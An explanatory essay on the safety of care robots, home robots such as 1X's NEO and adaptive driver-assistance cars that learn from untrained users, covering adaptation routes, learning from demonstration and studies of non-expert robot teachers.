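# Safety of autonomous systems that adapt to untrained users

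## What changes when the user is untrained and the machine keeps learning?

Autonomous machines have worked alongside people for decades, mostly in places where an employer decides who may come near them. Airline pilots supervise autopilots, control-room staff run nuclear plants, and technicians look after robot arms behind fences. Safety in these places depends on good engineering, on the person in charge being trained on the machine, and on the machine behaving in service as it did when engineers approved it.

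Buyers of care robots, home robots and cars with driving automation often start using them without training, and some of these machines then change their behaviour in response to their users. Engineers can use safety practices from aviation and factories to protect these users, but only where those practices don't depend on a trained operator or on the machine's behaviour staying fixed.

### Two invented examples

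A hypothetical home robot brings hot drinks and medicines to an 84-year-old woman who lives alone. Three people correct it. The woman wants her cup near the edge of the table, where she can reach it. Her daughter wants it further back, where nobody will knock it over. A visiting carer wants one of the tablets to arrive only after food. The robot adjusts its routine after each correction. The hazards are ordinary ones: a scald, a missed dose or a double dose.

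The other invented machine is a car with driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road throughout. This car learns how closely its driver likes to follow the vehicle ahead. Engineers measure following distance as a time gap, the number of seconds between one car passing a point and the next car reaching it. At 100 km/h a car covers about 28 metres each second, so if the car learns to keep a one-second gap instead of two, it has about 28 metres less room to stop, and the driver may be perfectly happy with the change.

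### Who counts as trained

An untrained user is someone who uses or is served by a machine without having to be taught, tested or licensed on that machine. A trained operator is someone whom an employer has selected, taught and tested on the specific machine, and whom the employer rechecks periodically. A driving licence shows that its holder could once steer, brake and read road signs, but the examiner probably never asked what a driver-assistance system does when the lane markings fade. A licensed driver is therefore an untrained user of the automation, as is an experienced carer who works with a care robot for the first time.

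The robotics industry makes a similar distinction when it counts its products. The International Federation of Robotics' *World Robotics* (2025) defines a consumer robot as one that needs no professional training for setup or safe operation, and a professional robot as one that needs a trained operator. Professional caregivers count as laypersons if nobody has specifically trained them to use robots. General occupational safety training can be enough for an operator to count as trained, which is less than an airline requires.

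The International Federation of Robotics had to write its own definitions of personal and professional robots because the 2021 edition of the international vocabulary standard for robots uses both labels but defines neither. The standard gives examples of each, and cooking, cleaning and handling objects appear under both. An earlier edition, which the International Federation of Robotics (2021) quoted, described personal robots as machines used "usually by laypersons" and professional ones as machines usually run by a properly trained operator.

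### What counts as learning

Adaptation is a change in a machine's behaviour after sale that comes from data about its use. It is called personalisation when it makes the machine behave differently for a particular user or household. Both invented machines personalise. For example, another family's robot would put the cup somewhere else.

A manufacturer update is a new version of the software that the maker sends to many machines at once, often after training it on data from all of them. A personalised change happens in a single machine while someone is using it. The two can look alike to the user, because both change how the machine behaves. The difference matters a lot for safety, because the maker can test an update before sending it out, but no engineer sees a personalised change unless the maker has built in a check.

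A frozen model is a learned model whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) no longer change once it is approved and in use. A machine that runs on a frozen model can still change its behaviour. For example, a robot could keep a list of household preferences, such as "tea at four, cup on the left", and behave differently as the list grew.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the same distinction under different names, separating "learned" AI, which is static in service, from "learning" AI, which is dynamic. According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, what matters for safety is whether the algorithm stays under the designer's direct control or adapts in the environment where it operates. Designers can assure a learned system during design and validation, the agency wrote in a passage reproduced by Urban Air Mobility News. A learning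 system keeps changing after that, and it may adapt in ways that make its performance worse and weaken its "original safety profile", as Military & Aerospace Electronics quoted the FAA in *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. The agency wants separate assurance methods for the two.

### What operator training does for safety

Training serves at least five purposes, not just teaching people which button to press, and most of them go unmet in a home or a private car.

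Airlines choose which candidates to train as pilots, and doctors examine them. People get care robots because they need care, not because anyone has selected them as suitable operators. BSI's *Robots at your service*, a consumer guide from the British standards body, warns that some of the people around these robots may be vulnerable through age, illness or disability. The woman in the example may have poor eyesight or forget whether she has taken a tablet, which could be why her family bought the robot.

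Training also teaches people the limits of what a machine can do. The FAA says aviation's experience with complex automation shows that pilots need a solid understanding of its modes, its operation and the ways it malfunctions. It also warns that pilots who treat software as a person may expect it to fail as a person would, which it does not. An instructor can correct this misunderstanding in a pilot, but it can last for years in a home, where a robot may have a name and a friendly voice.

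Pilots also rehearse emergencies in simulators until the response is close to habit, whereas a driver whose car fails to slow down has to respond without having practised. The University of York's *Considering human/machine interactions* sensibly recommends that when safety requires a particular behaviour from a person, designers find out whether the person will be able to do it. Its example is Tesla's Autopilot, which requires a driver to stay vigilant while the automation does most of the driving.

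Employers retest operators because skills fade and equipment changes. Owners of home robots and private cars are not retested on the automation. This matters less when the machine is fixed, because owners learn from experience. A household soon learns, for example, that the robot vacuum gets stuck under the sofa. If the machine adapts, what the household learned in March may be wrong by June, and no one is scheduled to tell them.

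Lastly, trained operators report faults. Airlines and regulators look for warning signs in data from routine flights so that they can act before an accident. An untrained user who finds her tea in the wrong place just moves the cup or tells the robot to do it differently. A connected robot can send logs to its maker automatically, which partly makes up for the missing reports, but a log of normal-looking movements may not show that the user thought something was wrong. If the robot also learns from her complaint, it may stop misplacing the cup while the underlying fault, such as a badly calibrated camera, remains.

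### Risk and expertise

In 2017, Laura Major and Caroline Harriott, then engineers at the US laboratory Draper, proposed characterising the challenges of consumer autonomy by the risk of the operation and the expertise of the user. In the same paper, *Autonomous Agents in the Wild* (printed in 2020), they argued that recent accidents with everyday autonomous machines resembled accidents that aviation had learned to prevent decades earlier.

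Their ideas paper is based on case studies. Wright (2017), in *Blue Sky Ideas Conference Track held at International Symposium on Robotics Research*, lists it as one of two third-place winners among 15 submissions to a track for visionary proposals. The framework is useful for seeing where a machine stands, but it is not a measured scale.

Major gave a plainer version in *Great Innovative Idea- Autonomous Agents in the Wild* (Wright, 2018). Experts have long used advanced automation to monitor and control large jets and nuclear power plants. Now consumers who know little about its limits use it for safety-critical tasks such as driving. Two of the placements below are based on that account. The other three are illustrative and do not come from Major and Harriott.

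| System | Risk of the operation | Expertise of the user | Basis for the placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | High | High | Major's account in Wright |
| Car with driver assistance | High | Low | Major's account in Wright |
| Factory robot arm | High for anyone within reach, low while the fence keeps people out | High | Illustrative |
| Care robot | Low for conversation, high for hot drinks and medicines | Low | Illustrative |
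| Robot vacuum | Low | Low | Illustrative |

Risk depends on the whole arrangement, not just the machine. Factory robots, for example, have traditionally been kept apart from people. In *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014) point out that traditional robot safety consisted of demonstrating that this isolation worked, which is usually much easier than demonstrating that the robot's own technology is safe. A care robot cannot be isolated in this way because it has to come close enough to a person to hand over a cup.

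### Separating the two variables

Risk and expertise do not show whether the machine changes after sale, so a two-by-two table classifies systems by the user's training and the machine's behaviour over time. The placements are again illustrative.

| | Fixed machine | Adapting machine |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained operator** | ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft | Moxi, a hospital delivery robot |
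| **Untrained user** | An early Roomba robot vacuum | Paro, a robotic seal used in dementia care |

ACAS X is in the fixed column because its machine learning took place before the system went into an aircraft, and it does not change while the pilot uses it. The FAA explains that its designers used machine learning to develop weighted risk models, which replaced the older scenario-based algorithms.

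The Roomba is harder to classify. MIT News' *What to Expect When You're Expecting Robots*, an article on a later book by Major and the roboticist Julie Shah, groups Roombas with factory machines as tools that carry out specific programmed tasks in controlled environments. But *Towards Cognitive Robots That People Accept in Their Home* (Moorman, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay, 2022) cites the Roomba's maker, iRobot, as an example of at-home learning already in use. Both descriptions can be right, because a product line can change category while looking much the same: the first Roombas cleaned without keeping a map of the house, and later models build one.

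Moorman and colleagues cite Moxi and Paro in the same passage, without describing what either robot learns. Moxi's place in the upper row is also debatable. The International Federation of Robotics counts delivery robots as professional machines that need a trained operator, but a patient who meets one in a corridor has had no training. Factory robots that learn from demonstration, by copying a task that a worker shows them, are another candidate for that cell. Their place is debatable too, since Eder and colleagues note that the method is attractive because non-experts can use it.

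### Why the untrained user with an adapting machine is the hard case

An airline buys the aircraft, engineers determine how its automation behaves, pilots supervise it, and passengers share the risk with the crew. In a home with an adapting robot, one person can hold all of these roles. The 84-year-old woman is the customer, and her corrections teach the robot. She is also the only person in the room who can notice that it has brought the wrong tablet, and she bears the risk of taking it.

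The roles also conflict. Consumer companies design products to delight users, and Major argues in Wright that this is often at odds with giving people the right information at the right time. In her view, users of safety-critical products must know enough to predict failures and compensate for them, because failures are inevitable. A robot that stops to ask about every tablet would keep its owner better informed, but she might well switch it off.

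Teaching a machine also interferes with supervising it. A driver who has taught a car to follow one second behind the car ahead is comfortable with that gap, and so is a poor judge of whether it is too short. Moorman and colleagues proposed a relevant experiment but reported no results. Participants would watch a robot either download a skill or learn it, in some versions with a person's help, and would then watch it handle a knife and medicines, with a red stop button within reach. The researchers predicted that people would trust the robot more if they had watched it learn, even though its final performance would be the same in every condition. If they are right, watching a robot learn leads people to trust it more than its performance justifies.

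Eder and colleagues observe that a human teacher can steer a robot towards safe behaviour but is exposed to its mistakes while it learns. In reinforcement learning, where a machine tries actions and receives rewards or penalties, it has to perform some bad actions to find out that they are bad. A careful demonstration doesn't guarantee safety either. In an experiment they cite, a robot learned to swing up a pendulum from a human example, but its hand moved quite differently from the human's because its grip and hand were different. A safety check on the demonstration might therefore not hold for what the robot does.

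A trained operator can compare an adapting machine's behaviour with what it is supposed to do and take it out of service when it drifts. If the machine is fixed, its maker can study how untrained people misuse it and design against those mistakes, because it will behave the same way next year. Both safeguards weaken when an untrained person uses an adapting machine, because the user doesn't know how the machine should behave and the maker is studying behaviour that will differ from house to house.

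The combination of an untrained user and a machine that keeps learning matters more when the risk is higher, so Major and Harriott's risk variable is still needed. Paro, a robotic seal, has this combination, but the worst it is likely to learn is an annoying habit. A robot that carries boiling water could learn to do something that burns someone.

Fixing the robot's behavior at the factory would restore the maker's ability to test it, but the robot could then not adapt to its user at home. Moorman and colleagues consider it intractable to program every function of an assistive robot in advance, because people who receive care have individual needs that change. If the woman's reach got shorter over a winter, a robot that could not learn would go on putting the hot cup where she could reach it in the autumn.

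## What do today's care robots and cars learn from the people who use them?

Suppose the 84-year-old woman's robot starts putting her cup closer to her. She may have changed a setting, the robot may have adjusted to where she picks up her cups, her daughter may have shown it a new routine, or the maker may have sent an update. Advertisers call all of these learning, but different people control them, and some are much more common than others in products on sale.

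### Four routes of adaptation

The simplest way for these systems to learn from users is to store facts and settings. For example, a robot can keep a list of household preferences without changing its model.

A machine can also tune parameters to one user. The invented car could do this with a one-line rule. After each trip it compares its current time gap, *g*, with the gap that the driver kept when driving manually, *d*, and moves part of the way towards it:

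new *g* = *g* + *a*(*d* − *g*)

Here *a* is the learning rate, which sets how much the car shifts its following gap towards the driver's after each trip. Suppose the car starts with a two-second gap, the driver keeps a one-second gap and *a* is 0.1. The first trip shortens the car's gap by 0.1 seconds, which is less than three metres at 100 km/h. After ten trips the gap is about 1.35 seconds, and the car has lost about 18 metres of stopping room at that speed, in steps that may each have been too small to notice.

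People can also teach a machine new skills on site, for example by guiding a robot's arm through a task. Finally, manufacturers issue updates that change many machines at once.

| Route | Who decides that behaviour changes | Whether the user is told |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered facts and settings | The user, if she enters them; the software, if it picks them out of conversation | She knows what she entered, but perhaps not what the software kept |
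| Parameters tuned to one user | The maker writes the rule and the user's habits supply the numbers | Often only once, when she switches the feature on |
| New skills taught on site | Whoever does the teaching | The teacher knows, but others in the home may not |
| Manufacturer updates | The maker | Perhaps through release notes, which may not describe every change in movement |

Tuned parameters are the oddest case, because nobody in the car example chose 1.35 seconds. The engineers chose a rule, which set that value from the way the driver drove.

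### NEO, a home robot with remote help

1X advertises its humanoid robot, NEO, as a robot that learns in the home. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) gives a price of $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription, and lists opening doors for guests, fetching items and turning off lights among the tasks NEO would do from the first day.

It is less clear how much else NEO can do alone. 1X's product page, *NEO Home Robot*, describes the robot as autonomous "by default", with "foundational autonomy" for early buyers. But The Jerusalem Post reported that the company's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, admitted that remote human operators would do most of the work at first. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech report from 2026, describes an early press demonstration in which NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and nearly fell while closing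 a dishwasher. A person in a virtual-reality headset controlled all of those movements.

The software may well have improved since that demonstration, but under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), the specifications on the company's website are only a general illustration of the product and carry no warranty.

1X sells the remote help as a feature called Expert Mode. When NEO doesn't know a chore, the owner schedules a session with a 1X employee and then gives that person access by voice or phone. The employee sees the home through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head. Lights around the robot's ears change colour during the session, turning blue according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. 1X promises to blur people and lets owners mark rooms as off limits, though SMARTmania points out that NEO then can't clean those rooms on its own either. 1X says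 its experts guide or supervise the robot, but BGR and SMARTmania both describe an employee operating it directly.

The sessions also produce training data. In an interview covered by Xataka's *Bern Bornich, CEO de 1X*, Børnich explained that when the autonomous model fails, a remote operator steps in and produces very high-quality data for retraining. 1X also trains on videos of people doing tasks and on general internet video, but Børnich puts operator recordings at the top of what he calls a data pyramid.

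According to SMARTmania, each session that an owner books with an expert improves the basic model that NEO runs on. An owner who books an expert to fold her laundry therefore helps train other people's robots as well as her own, so this kind of learning is mainly a manufacturer update. 1X also advertises that a session helps NEO "learn while getting the job done", but it doesn't explain on its product page or in its launch announcement whether anything learned stays in that one robot.

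SMARTmania reports that NEO owners can choose whether to share data from their homes and can withdraw permission at any time, although Børnich has spoken of a kind of social contract in which people who buy the robot in 2026 expect to supply data. An owner who refuses could presumably still receive updates that 1X trained on data from other people's homes.

There is less evidence that individual robots learn. NEO recalls earlier conversations and adapts its replies, so it learns by remembering facts. 1X's order page lists continuous AI-based calibration among the hardware specifications, but this probably corrects the robot's joints as they wear and has nothing to do with the owner's preferences. eWeek's *1X Opens US Factory, Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in First Year* reports that users can teach NEO new tasks by demonstrating them through a headset and controllers. But the order page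 describes the owner's headset as a way to control the robot remotely and doesn't mention teaching. 1X's own pages therefore give no clear evidence that an owner can teach NEO a physical skill that it keeps.

In January 2026 the company introduced the 1X World Model, announcing that NEO was "Starting to Learn On Its Own". The model generates a short video of the requested task being done, then turns the video into movements. It draws on a huge number of internet videos, so NEO can attempt tasks that nobody has demonstrated to it. That may reduce the need for remote experts, but the model isn't learning from the robot's owner. SMARTmania reports that it needed twelve seconds of computing for five seconds of movement and still had trouble with pouring, which would rule it out for the hot drinks in the example.

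Few outsiders have been able to check any of this at home. In *NEO Factory* (30 April 2026), 1X reported that buyers had reserved 10,000 robots in five days and that the first robots off the production line were going mainly to its staff for home testing. The company promised some customers their robots in 2026 and others later. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* gives the end of 2026 as the target for the first private deliveries.

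### Care robots already in use

Paro, the robotic seal, learns a little from the person holding it. According to its makers, it tries to repeat whatever it was doing when someone stroked it and to avoid whatever it did just before someone hit it. It can also learn to respond to a new name. This is a simple form of reinforcement learning that happens inside each robot, without an engineer checking the result.

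ElliQ, a talking tabletop device, works mostly by remembering what people tell it. Its maker, Intuition Robotics, says it uses this in later conversations and suggestions. It has no arms and can't move around the home. New York State's Office for the Aging began supplying it to older residents in 2022.

ElliQ could do harm with a badly timed medicine reminder, but it can't carry things. A robot like NEO, which can carry 25 kilograms, is a greater physical risk if it learns the wrong thing. Most of NEO's known learning happens at the company.

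### What cars learn from their drivers

The invented car is similar to a real product. In October 2019 Hyundai Motor Group announced a smart cruise control that uses machine learning to imitate the driver, and it went on sale the following year in the Genesis GV80. Smart cruise control manages speed and following distance. Drivers could already choose among a few fixed distances, but Hyundai argued that these couldn't match how a person's driving varies with speed and traffic.

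According to Hyundai, the car's camera and radar collect data while the person drives, and a computer uses it to work out how far the driver stays behind other vehicles and how quickly they accelerate and react to changing conditions. The system can distinguish more than 10,000 patterns and keeps updating them as the driver's style changes. Hyundai also said it had programmed the system not to learn unsafe driving. This is the right kind of limit, but the announcement did not state the shortest gap that the car would accept.

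This is parameter tuning of speed and distance only. Drivers can teach some Volkswagen electric cars on site, to a limited extent. The driver parks manually, the car records roughly the last 50 metres, and it can then repeat the manoeuvre under the driver's supervision. Because the driver chooses to save each manoeuvre, they know exactly when the car has learned something. Hyundai's continuous updating doesn't ensure this.

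Driving profiles involve no learning. Tesla, for example, has let users of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which is driver assistance despite its name, choose how assertively the car drives by selecting a profile such as Chill, Standard or Hurry. Tesla also trains its driving software on data from customers' cars and distributes new versions over the internet, but a car that improves this way hasn't necessarily learned anything about its own driver.

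In *Personalized Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*, a field experiment first released in 2023, Can Cui and colleagues at Purdue University let people talk to a real automated car. A language model turned remarks such as "I am really in a hurry now" into driving commands, and a memory stored each person's earlier requests and reactions. Adding the memory reduced how often the human driver took over by up to about 65%. Takeovers measure drivers' satisfaction more than their safety, however, since a driver who likes to follow only one second behind the car ahead has no reason to take over when the automated car does the same.

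People also may not want a car to copy them. Chandrayee Basu and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator for *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?* (2017). Participants preferred a more defensive style than their own, and they tended to believe that the style they chose was theirs. The study was small and a simulator can't reproduce real danger, but the result is a good reason for carmakers to ask drivers which gap they want instead of inferring it from how they drive.

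### The case for adaptation

A machine that never adapts has its own risks, and designers can't avoid them by building for the average person. In 1952 Gilbert Daniels, a researcher for the US Air Force, compared 4,063 airmen on ten body measurements. He counted roughly the middle 30% of the group as average on each measurement, and no airman was average on all ten. A care robot has to fit a person's reach, grip, eyesight, hearing, memory and daily routine, so a fixed design could easily suit nobody.

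Settings can probably handle many household preferences, just as an adjustable seat solves the airmen's problem without learning anything. A setting for where to put the cup would be safer than a robot that guesses. But settings only work if someone knows what to change and remembers to change it. A person whose eyesight or memory is getting worse may be the last to notice. Someone who struggles with a settings menu may be the one who most needs a different setting, and may end up stretching for a hot cup if nobody changes it.

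A group of researchers has proposed in *Science Robotics* that robots should go well beyond settings, learning alongside people and adapting to new partners, roles and cultures over time. One of them, Sharmita Dey of ETH Zurich, discussed the idea in Nautilus' *How to Build a Trustworthy Robot*. A care robot would build up a model of the person it looks after. The magazine's example is Sally, a 96-year-old who gets anxious in the evenings and resists reminders unless they follow a favourite song. A robot that learned this might get her to take her medicine when a fixed reminder would fail.

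No robot in the interview yet does what the proposal recommends. Paro makes seal noises and doesn't talk, although Nautilus credits it with scripted conversation and medicine reminders. Dey lists balancing adaptation with safety constraints among the biggest design problems, and she accepts that developers don't control the experiences a robot learns from once it's in use. She would teach the robot under controlled conditions before releasing it, and keep people supervising what it learns.

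Adaptation can also make users feel more in control if they direct it. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people to imagine using four versions of a household robot. The first was fully autonomous, the second learned from the user's demonstrations, a hired professional operated the third remotely, and the user operated the fourth. Participants rated their sense of agency, or how much they felt in control, on a five-point scale.

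In the researchers' statistical model, the robot that learned from its user scored about 0.9 points lower than the one the user operated, the fully autonomous robot about 1.9 points lower, and the professionally operated one about 2.0 points lower. People most disliked having a third party program or operate the robot, and they minded autonomy itself less. For riskier tasks, such as making a snack for a child with allergies, they cared more about keeping control themselves.

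Yang and colleagues cite earlier work that links a greater sense of control to better health and well-being in older adults, so this may matter for more than comfort. However, all of their participants were between 18 and 34, most had been to college, and none used the robots they rated, so the study can't show how an older adult would feel after a month of using one.

In the best-known trial in real homes, Caitlyn Clabaugh and colleagues placed a small tabletop robot with 17 families for about a month each. They published the results in 2019 as *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children With Autism Spectrum Disorders*. The children, aged three to seven, played number games on a tablet while the robot gave instructions and encouragement. The robot ran without an operator and used reinforcement learning to adjust the difficulty of the games and the amount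 of help it gave, based on how each child was doing.

The robot adapted to each child's ability, every child improved at the skills it taught, and the children were engaged most of the time. This shows that a robot can personalise itself in ordinary homes for weeks. But every child had the adapting robot, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from adaptation rather than from a month of practice with an appealing toy. A wrong guess by this robot also did very little harm, since the child just got a sum that was too easy or too hard.

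## How well can an untrained person teach a robot?

The person teaching a home robot may never have taught a machine anything. Suppose the 84-year-old woman's daughter wants the robot to bring hot tea from the kitchen counter to the table by her mother's chair. She can't write a program, so she uses learning from demonstration, in which she either performs the task herself or guides the robot through it.

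### From a guided arm to a skill

The daughter begins by splitting the job into skills, such as "go to the cup", "close the gripper", "carry the cup to the table" and "open the gripper". Choosing them well is hard. "Move left" has no goal, so it's too vague to be useful. "Fetch the blue mug from beside the kettle" is so specific that the robot would need a new lesson for every mug.

Next she shows the robot each skill. In kinesthetic teaching, a common method, she takes hold of the robot's arm and moves it herself. *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks* (2025) describes a controller that supports the arm's weight and lowers its stiffness and damping, so that the joints move easily and a person can steer the gripper along a path.

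Sensors in the joints record the movement, but according to *A Practical Roadmap to Learning from Demonstration for Robotic Manipulators in Manufacturing* (2024), their force readings are unreliable while a person guides the arm, so the robot can't learn from them how hard to push. Ajaykumar and Huang (2023) point out in *Multimodal Robot Programming by Demonstration* that the method also ignores speech and gaze, which people naturally use when they show each other a task. If the visiting carer said "only after she's eaten" while guiding the arm towards the tablets, the robot would record only the movement.

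Software then fits a motion model, a formula that reproduces the recorded path and adapts it to new starting and finishing points. When the robot replays the skill, it first locates the relevant object. In *Teaching the Teacher*, Moorman, Luebbers and colleagues (2026) tracked objects with printed markers. If a person's demonstration ended five inches above a bucket, the robot would later stop five inches above the bucket, wherever the bucket was. This worked only if the teacher named the bucket as the target. Otherwise the robot returned to the spot where the demonstration had ended, even if the bucket had moved.

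### How a taught movement can stretch badly

Moorman and colleagues fitted each skill from a single demonstration, using a motion model called a dynamic movement primitive. Auke Ijspeert, Jun Nakanishi and Stefan Schaal introduced this kind of model in 2002. It moves the gripper as if a spring were pulling it to the goal, and adds a learned push that bends the path into the shape the teacher showed. In its original form, the model for one direction of movement, such as height, is:

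τ · d*v*/d*t* = *K*(*g* − *x*) − *Dv* + (*g* − *x*₀) · *f*(*s*)

τ · d*x*/d*t* = *v*

τ · d*s*/d*t* = −α*s*

*f*(*s*) = *s* · Σ *w*ᵢψᵢ(*s*) / Σ ψᵢ(*s*)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *x* and *v* | The gripper's current height, and its speed multiplied by τ |
| *x*₀ and *g* | The starting height and the goal height |
| *K* and *D* | The stiffness of the imaginary spring, and the damping that stops it from overshooting |
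| τ | The time scale (a larger value makes the movement slower) |
| *s* | A clock that starts at 1 and falls towards 0, at a rate set by α |
| *f* | The learned push, known as the forcing term |
| ψᵢ and *w*ᵢ | Overlapping bumps, each covering one part of the movement, and the weight that the software learns for each bump |

To fit the model, the software uses the recorded positions, speeds and accelerations to solve the first equation for *f* at each moment. It then picks the weights that best reproduce those values. This is quick, and one demonstration is enough. As *s* approaches zero, the learned push fades and the spring still pulls the gripper to the goal.

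The trouble comes from the factor (*g* − *x*₀), which multiplies the learned push by the distance between start and goal. Suppose the daughter moves a cup from the counter to a tray whose surface is 2 cm higher, and lifts it 10 cm on the way to clear the rim. The model stores this lift as five times the height difference, not as 10 cm. If she later asks the robot to put the cup on a shelf 12 cm above the counter, it lifts the cup 60 cm. Since τ hasn't changed, the movement takes the same time as before, so the robot moves six times as fast and would probably spill the cup's contents.

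Small height differences also cause trouble. If the tray is 2 cm lower than the counter, the path flips and the robot tries to push the cup 10 cm below where it started. If the two are level, the factor is zero and the robot doesn't lift the cup, so it hits the rim.

Later versions fix this by not multiplying the learned push by the distance, so the lift stays about the same size. But the teacher can't see which version a robot uses. After watching a perfect delivery to the tray, the daughter would have had no reason to expect anything different at the shelf.

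### An experiment with 48 teachers

Moorman and colleagues tested whether feedback from a robot's software could help people teach the robot. They asked 48 people to teach a robot arm to mix potting soil and to set a table. Participants first practised by guiding the arm to touch coloured blocks, then had up to 40 minutes to teach each kind of work.

The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 12. Everyone could replay a skill on the real arm and watch the result. The first group had only this. The second group also wore an augmented-reality headset, which showed an animated copy of the robot performing the learned skill in the real room, on up to four objects at once. In the third group, a language model, ChatGPT-4o, commented on people's lists of skills and on their demonstrations. The fourth group had both the headset and the language model.

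The arm then attempted six tasks in each domain. Participants knew about two of them while teaching. Two were new tasks that reused the same skills, such as a soil mix that also needed manure. The other two repeated the known tasks after the researchers moved the objects. The researchers scored the arm by the share of checkpoints it passed, such as closing the gripper while touching a fork.

| Feedback | All tasks | Known tasks | New tasks | Objects moved |
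|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot replay only | 0.193 | 0.333 | 0.184 | 0.063 |
| Augmented reality | 0.319 | 0.428 | 0.278 | 0.251 |
| Language model | 0.313 | 0.462 | 0.319 | 0.156 |
| Both | 0.556 | 0.661 | 0.571 | 0.435 |

A score of 0.556 means that the arm passed just over half of the checkpoints, not that it finished half of the tasks. Across all tasks, the group with both kinds of feedback did significantly better than each of the others. Neither the headset nor the language model on its own gave a statistically reliable improvement over replay, probably because people need help both choosing skills and seeing whether those skills will work. The language model helped only with choosing them. Its comments on demonstrations made no difference, partly because it sometimes misidentified or invented objects, and the researchers left the comments out of their final system.

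With replay only, the arm passed a third of the checkpoints on known tasks but about 6% once the objects had moved, the worst result in the table (last column). This matters in a home, where people move cups and chairs every day.

People who had the combined feedback spent longer teaching than those with only replay or only the headset. The researchers considered the extra time an expected tradeoff for skills that work in more situations.

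Participants also predicted how well the arm would do by rating four statements about each task. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far they were from the arm's actual score. People with both kinds of feedback came closer than people with replay only, both across all tasks and on unfamiliar ones, but the groups didn't differ significantly on known tasks. This measure may slightly overstate how much the feedback improved predictions. If most people expect success, their ratings will be closer to the score of an arm that succeeds more often, even if nobody has become better at predicting.

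None of these scores measures safety. The arm earned points for reaching checkpoints and lost none for knocking over a plate on the way or moving too fast, so a movement that was dangerous to someone sitting nearby could still earn full marks. The headset's animation also showed every grasp succeeding, so the user would see the tea arrive at the table even if the real gripper was going to drop it.

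The participants were 26 years old on average, much younger than the woman in the example and probably much younger than her daughter. The study also had no expert teachers for comparison, so the low scores may be partly due to the method, which learns each skill from one demonstration, rather than to the participants' teaching.

### Practice and live warnings

People get better at teaching robots with practice. Aliasghari, Ghafurian and colleagues (2024), in *How Non-experts Kinesthetically Teach a Robot over Multiple Sessions*, studied 28 people who had never taught a robot. The participants taught a humanoid four cleaning tasks in each of five sessions, with no instruction in teaching and no experimenter present. They became faster over the sessions and more successful at some of the tasks.

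Expertise may matter less for simpler kinds of learning. *How do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?* (2023) covers 40 people and 200 sessions with a robot that learned to recognise objects. Teaching styles varied widely, and experts taught differently from non-experts, but style had no effect on the robot's performance. This is encouraging, although teaching a robot to recognise a cup is much easier than teaching it to carry one.

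At home, people can teach a robot whenever they like, without scheduled sessions. The Honda Research Institute study *Train your robot in AR* (2025) tried to imitate this by leaving a headset in an office lobby for about 13 weeks. Staff and students could use it at any time to teach a virtual robot in a virtual kitchen. The researchers analysed data from 33 people, many of them engineers. Only 16 came back for a second session, but participants had little reason to return because the robot couldn't make real food.

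Users asked this robot to prepare something 84 times, and it carried out 23.4% of the requests in full. Most failures happened because it hadn't generalised far enough from what people had taught it. In 19 requests, the user had neither demonstrated the skill nor answered a question about it, and presumably assumed that the robot had worked it out. The robot had a plan for only six of these.

Warnings during the demonstration seem to help more than watching the result afterwards. Bilal, Ratnayake and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Design and Evaluation of AR-Based Real-Time Feedback System for Kinesthetic Robot Teaching*, with 36 novices and a seven-joint robot arm. One group of 12 watched the arm reproduce their demonstrations. Another group wore a headset that showed coloured warnings while they guided the arm, for example when a joint neared its limit or two parts of the arm came close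 together. The third group had both.

Everyone taught the arm to insert a block into a hole. They then taught it to pour a drink using an empty bottle, this time without any feedback. In the group that had only watched playback, 49% of the pouring demonstrations succeeded, compared with 82% to 83% in the other groups. People had evidently learned something about the arm that they retained after the warnings stopped.

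The benefit to the robot is less certain. The arm then poured successfully for 8 of the 12 teachers who had only watched playback, 11 who had received live warnings and 10 who had received both. These differences are small, and the researchers had trained the arm only on successful demonstrations. In a household, nobody would remove the bad ones. People taught with live warnings were quicker than the playback group, but they brought parts of the arm slightly closer together while pouring, with an average clearance of 10.7 cm against 12.4 cm.

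These participants were also about 26 years old on average, and the researchers excluded anyone who felt uncomfortable or scared around robots. A household that uses a robot may include older people and people who are nervous around it.

### Does the teacher know what the robot has learned?

Good teaching depends on the teacher's mental model, their idea of what the machine can do, what it will do next and when it fails. In *Understanding and Quantifying Human Factors in Programming from Demonstration*, Mehak, Jain and colleagues (2023) describe a robot's learned behaviour as a black box for non-experts, who struggle to tell what the robot has learned or how. One participant in Bilal and colleagues' experiment wasn't sure that the arm was learning at all, but said "it's definitely recording what I'm doing".

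Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, put a number on this problem. After each lesson they calculate a mismatch score, *S*:

*S* = 1 − (concepts that the robot learned and the teacher intended) / (all concepts that the robot learned)

A score of 0 means the robot learned only what the teacher meant to teach, and 1 means a complete mismatch. For example, if someone wants to teach "large" but shows the robot three small tokens, the robot learns "small" and scores 1. The score is also 1 if the robot learned nothing.

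The researchers tried this online with 150 people and a virtual robot that had to solve a puzzle like sudoku, with coloured shapes instead of digits. In each of up to 25 rounds, the teacher showed the robot three tokens and typed what they meant to teach. A language model matched those words to the concepts the robot could learn. One group of 50 received feedback based on the mismatch score, a second was told only whether the robot had learned anything, and the third received neither.

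On average, the mismatch group taught 10.5 of the 13 concepts, compared with 9.5 and 8.9 in the other groups. The advantage over the 9.5 group was barely statistically significant in a one-sided test. People in the mismatch group also didn't report understanding the robot any better. All three groups rated the correctness of their mental models at about 2 out of 5, and they were very frustrated. The feedback probably kept people from repeating mistakes but didn't show them how the robot learned.

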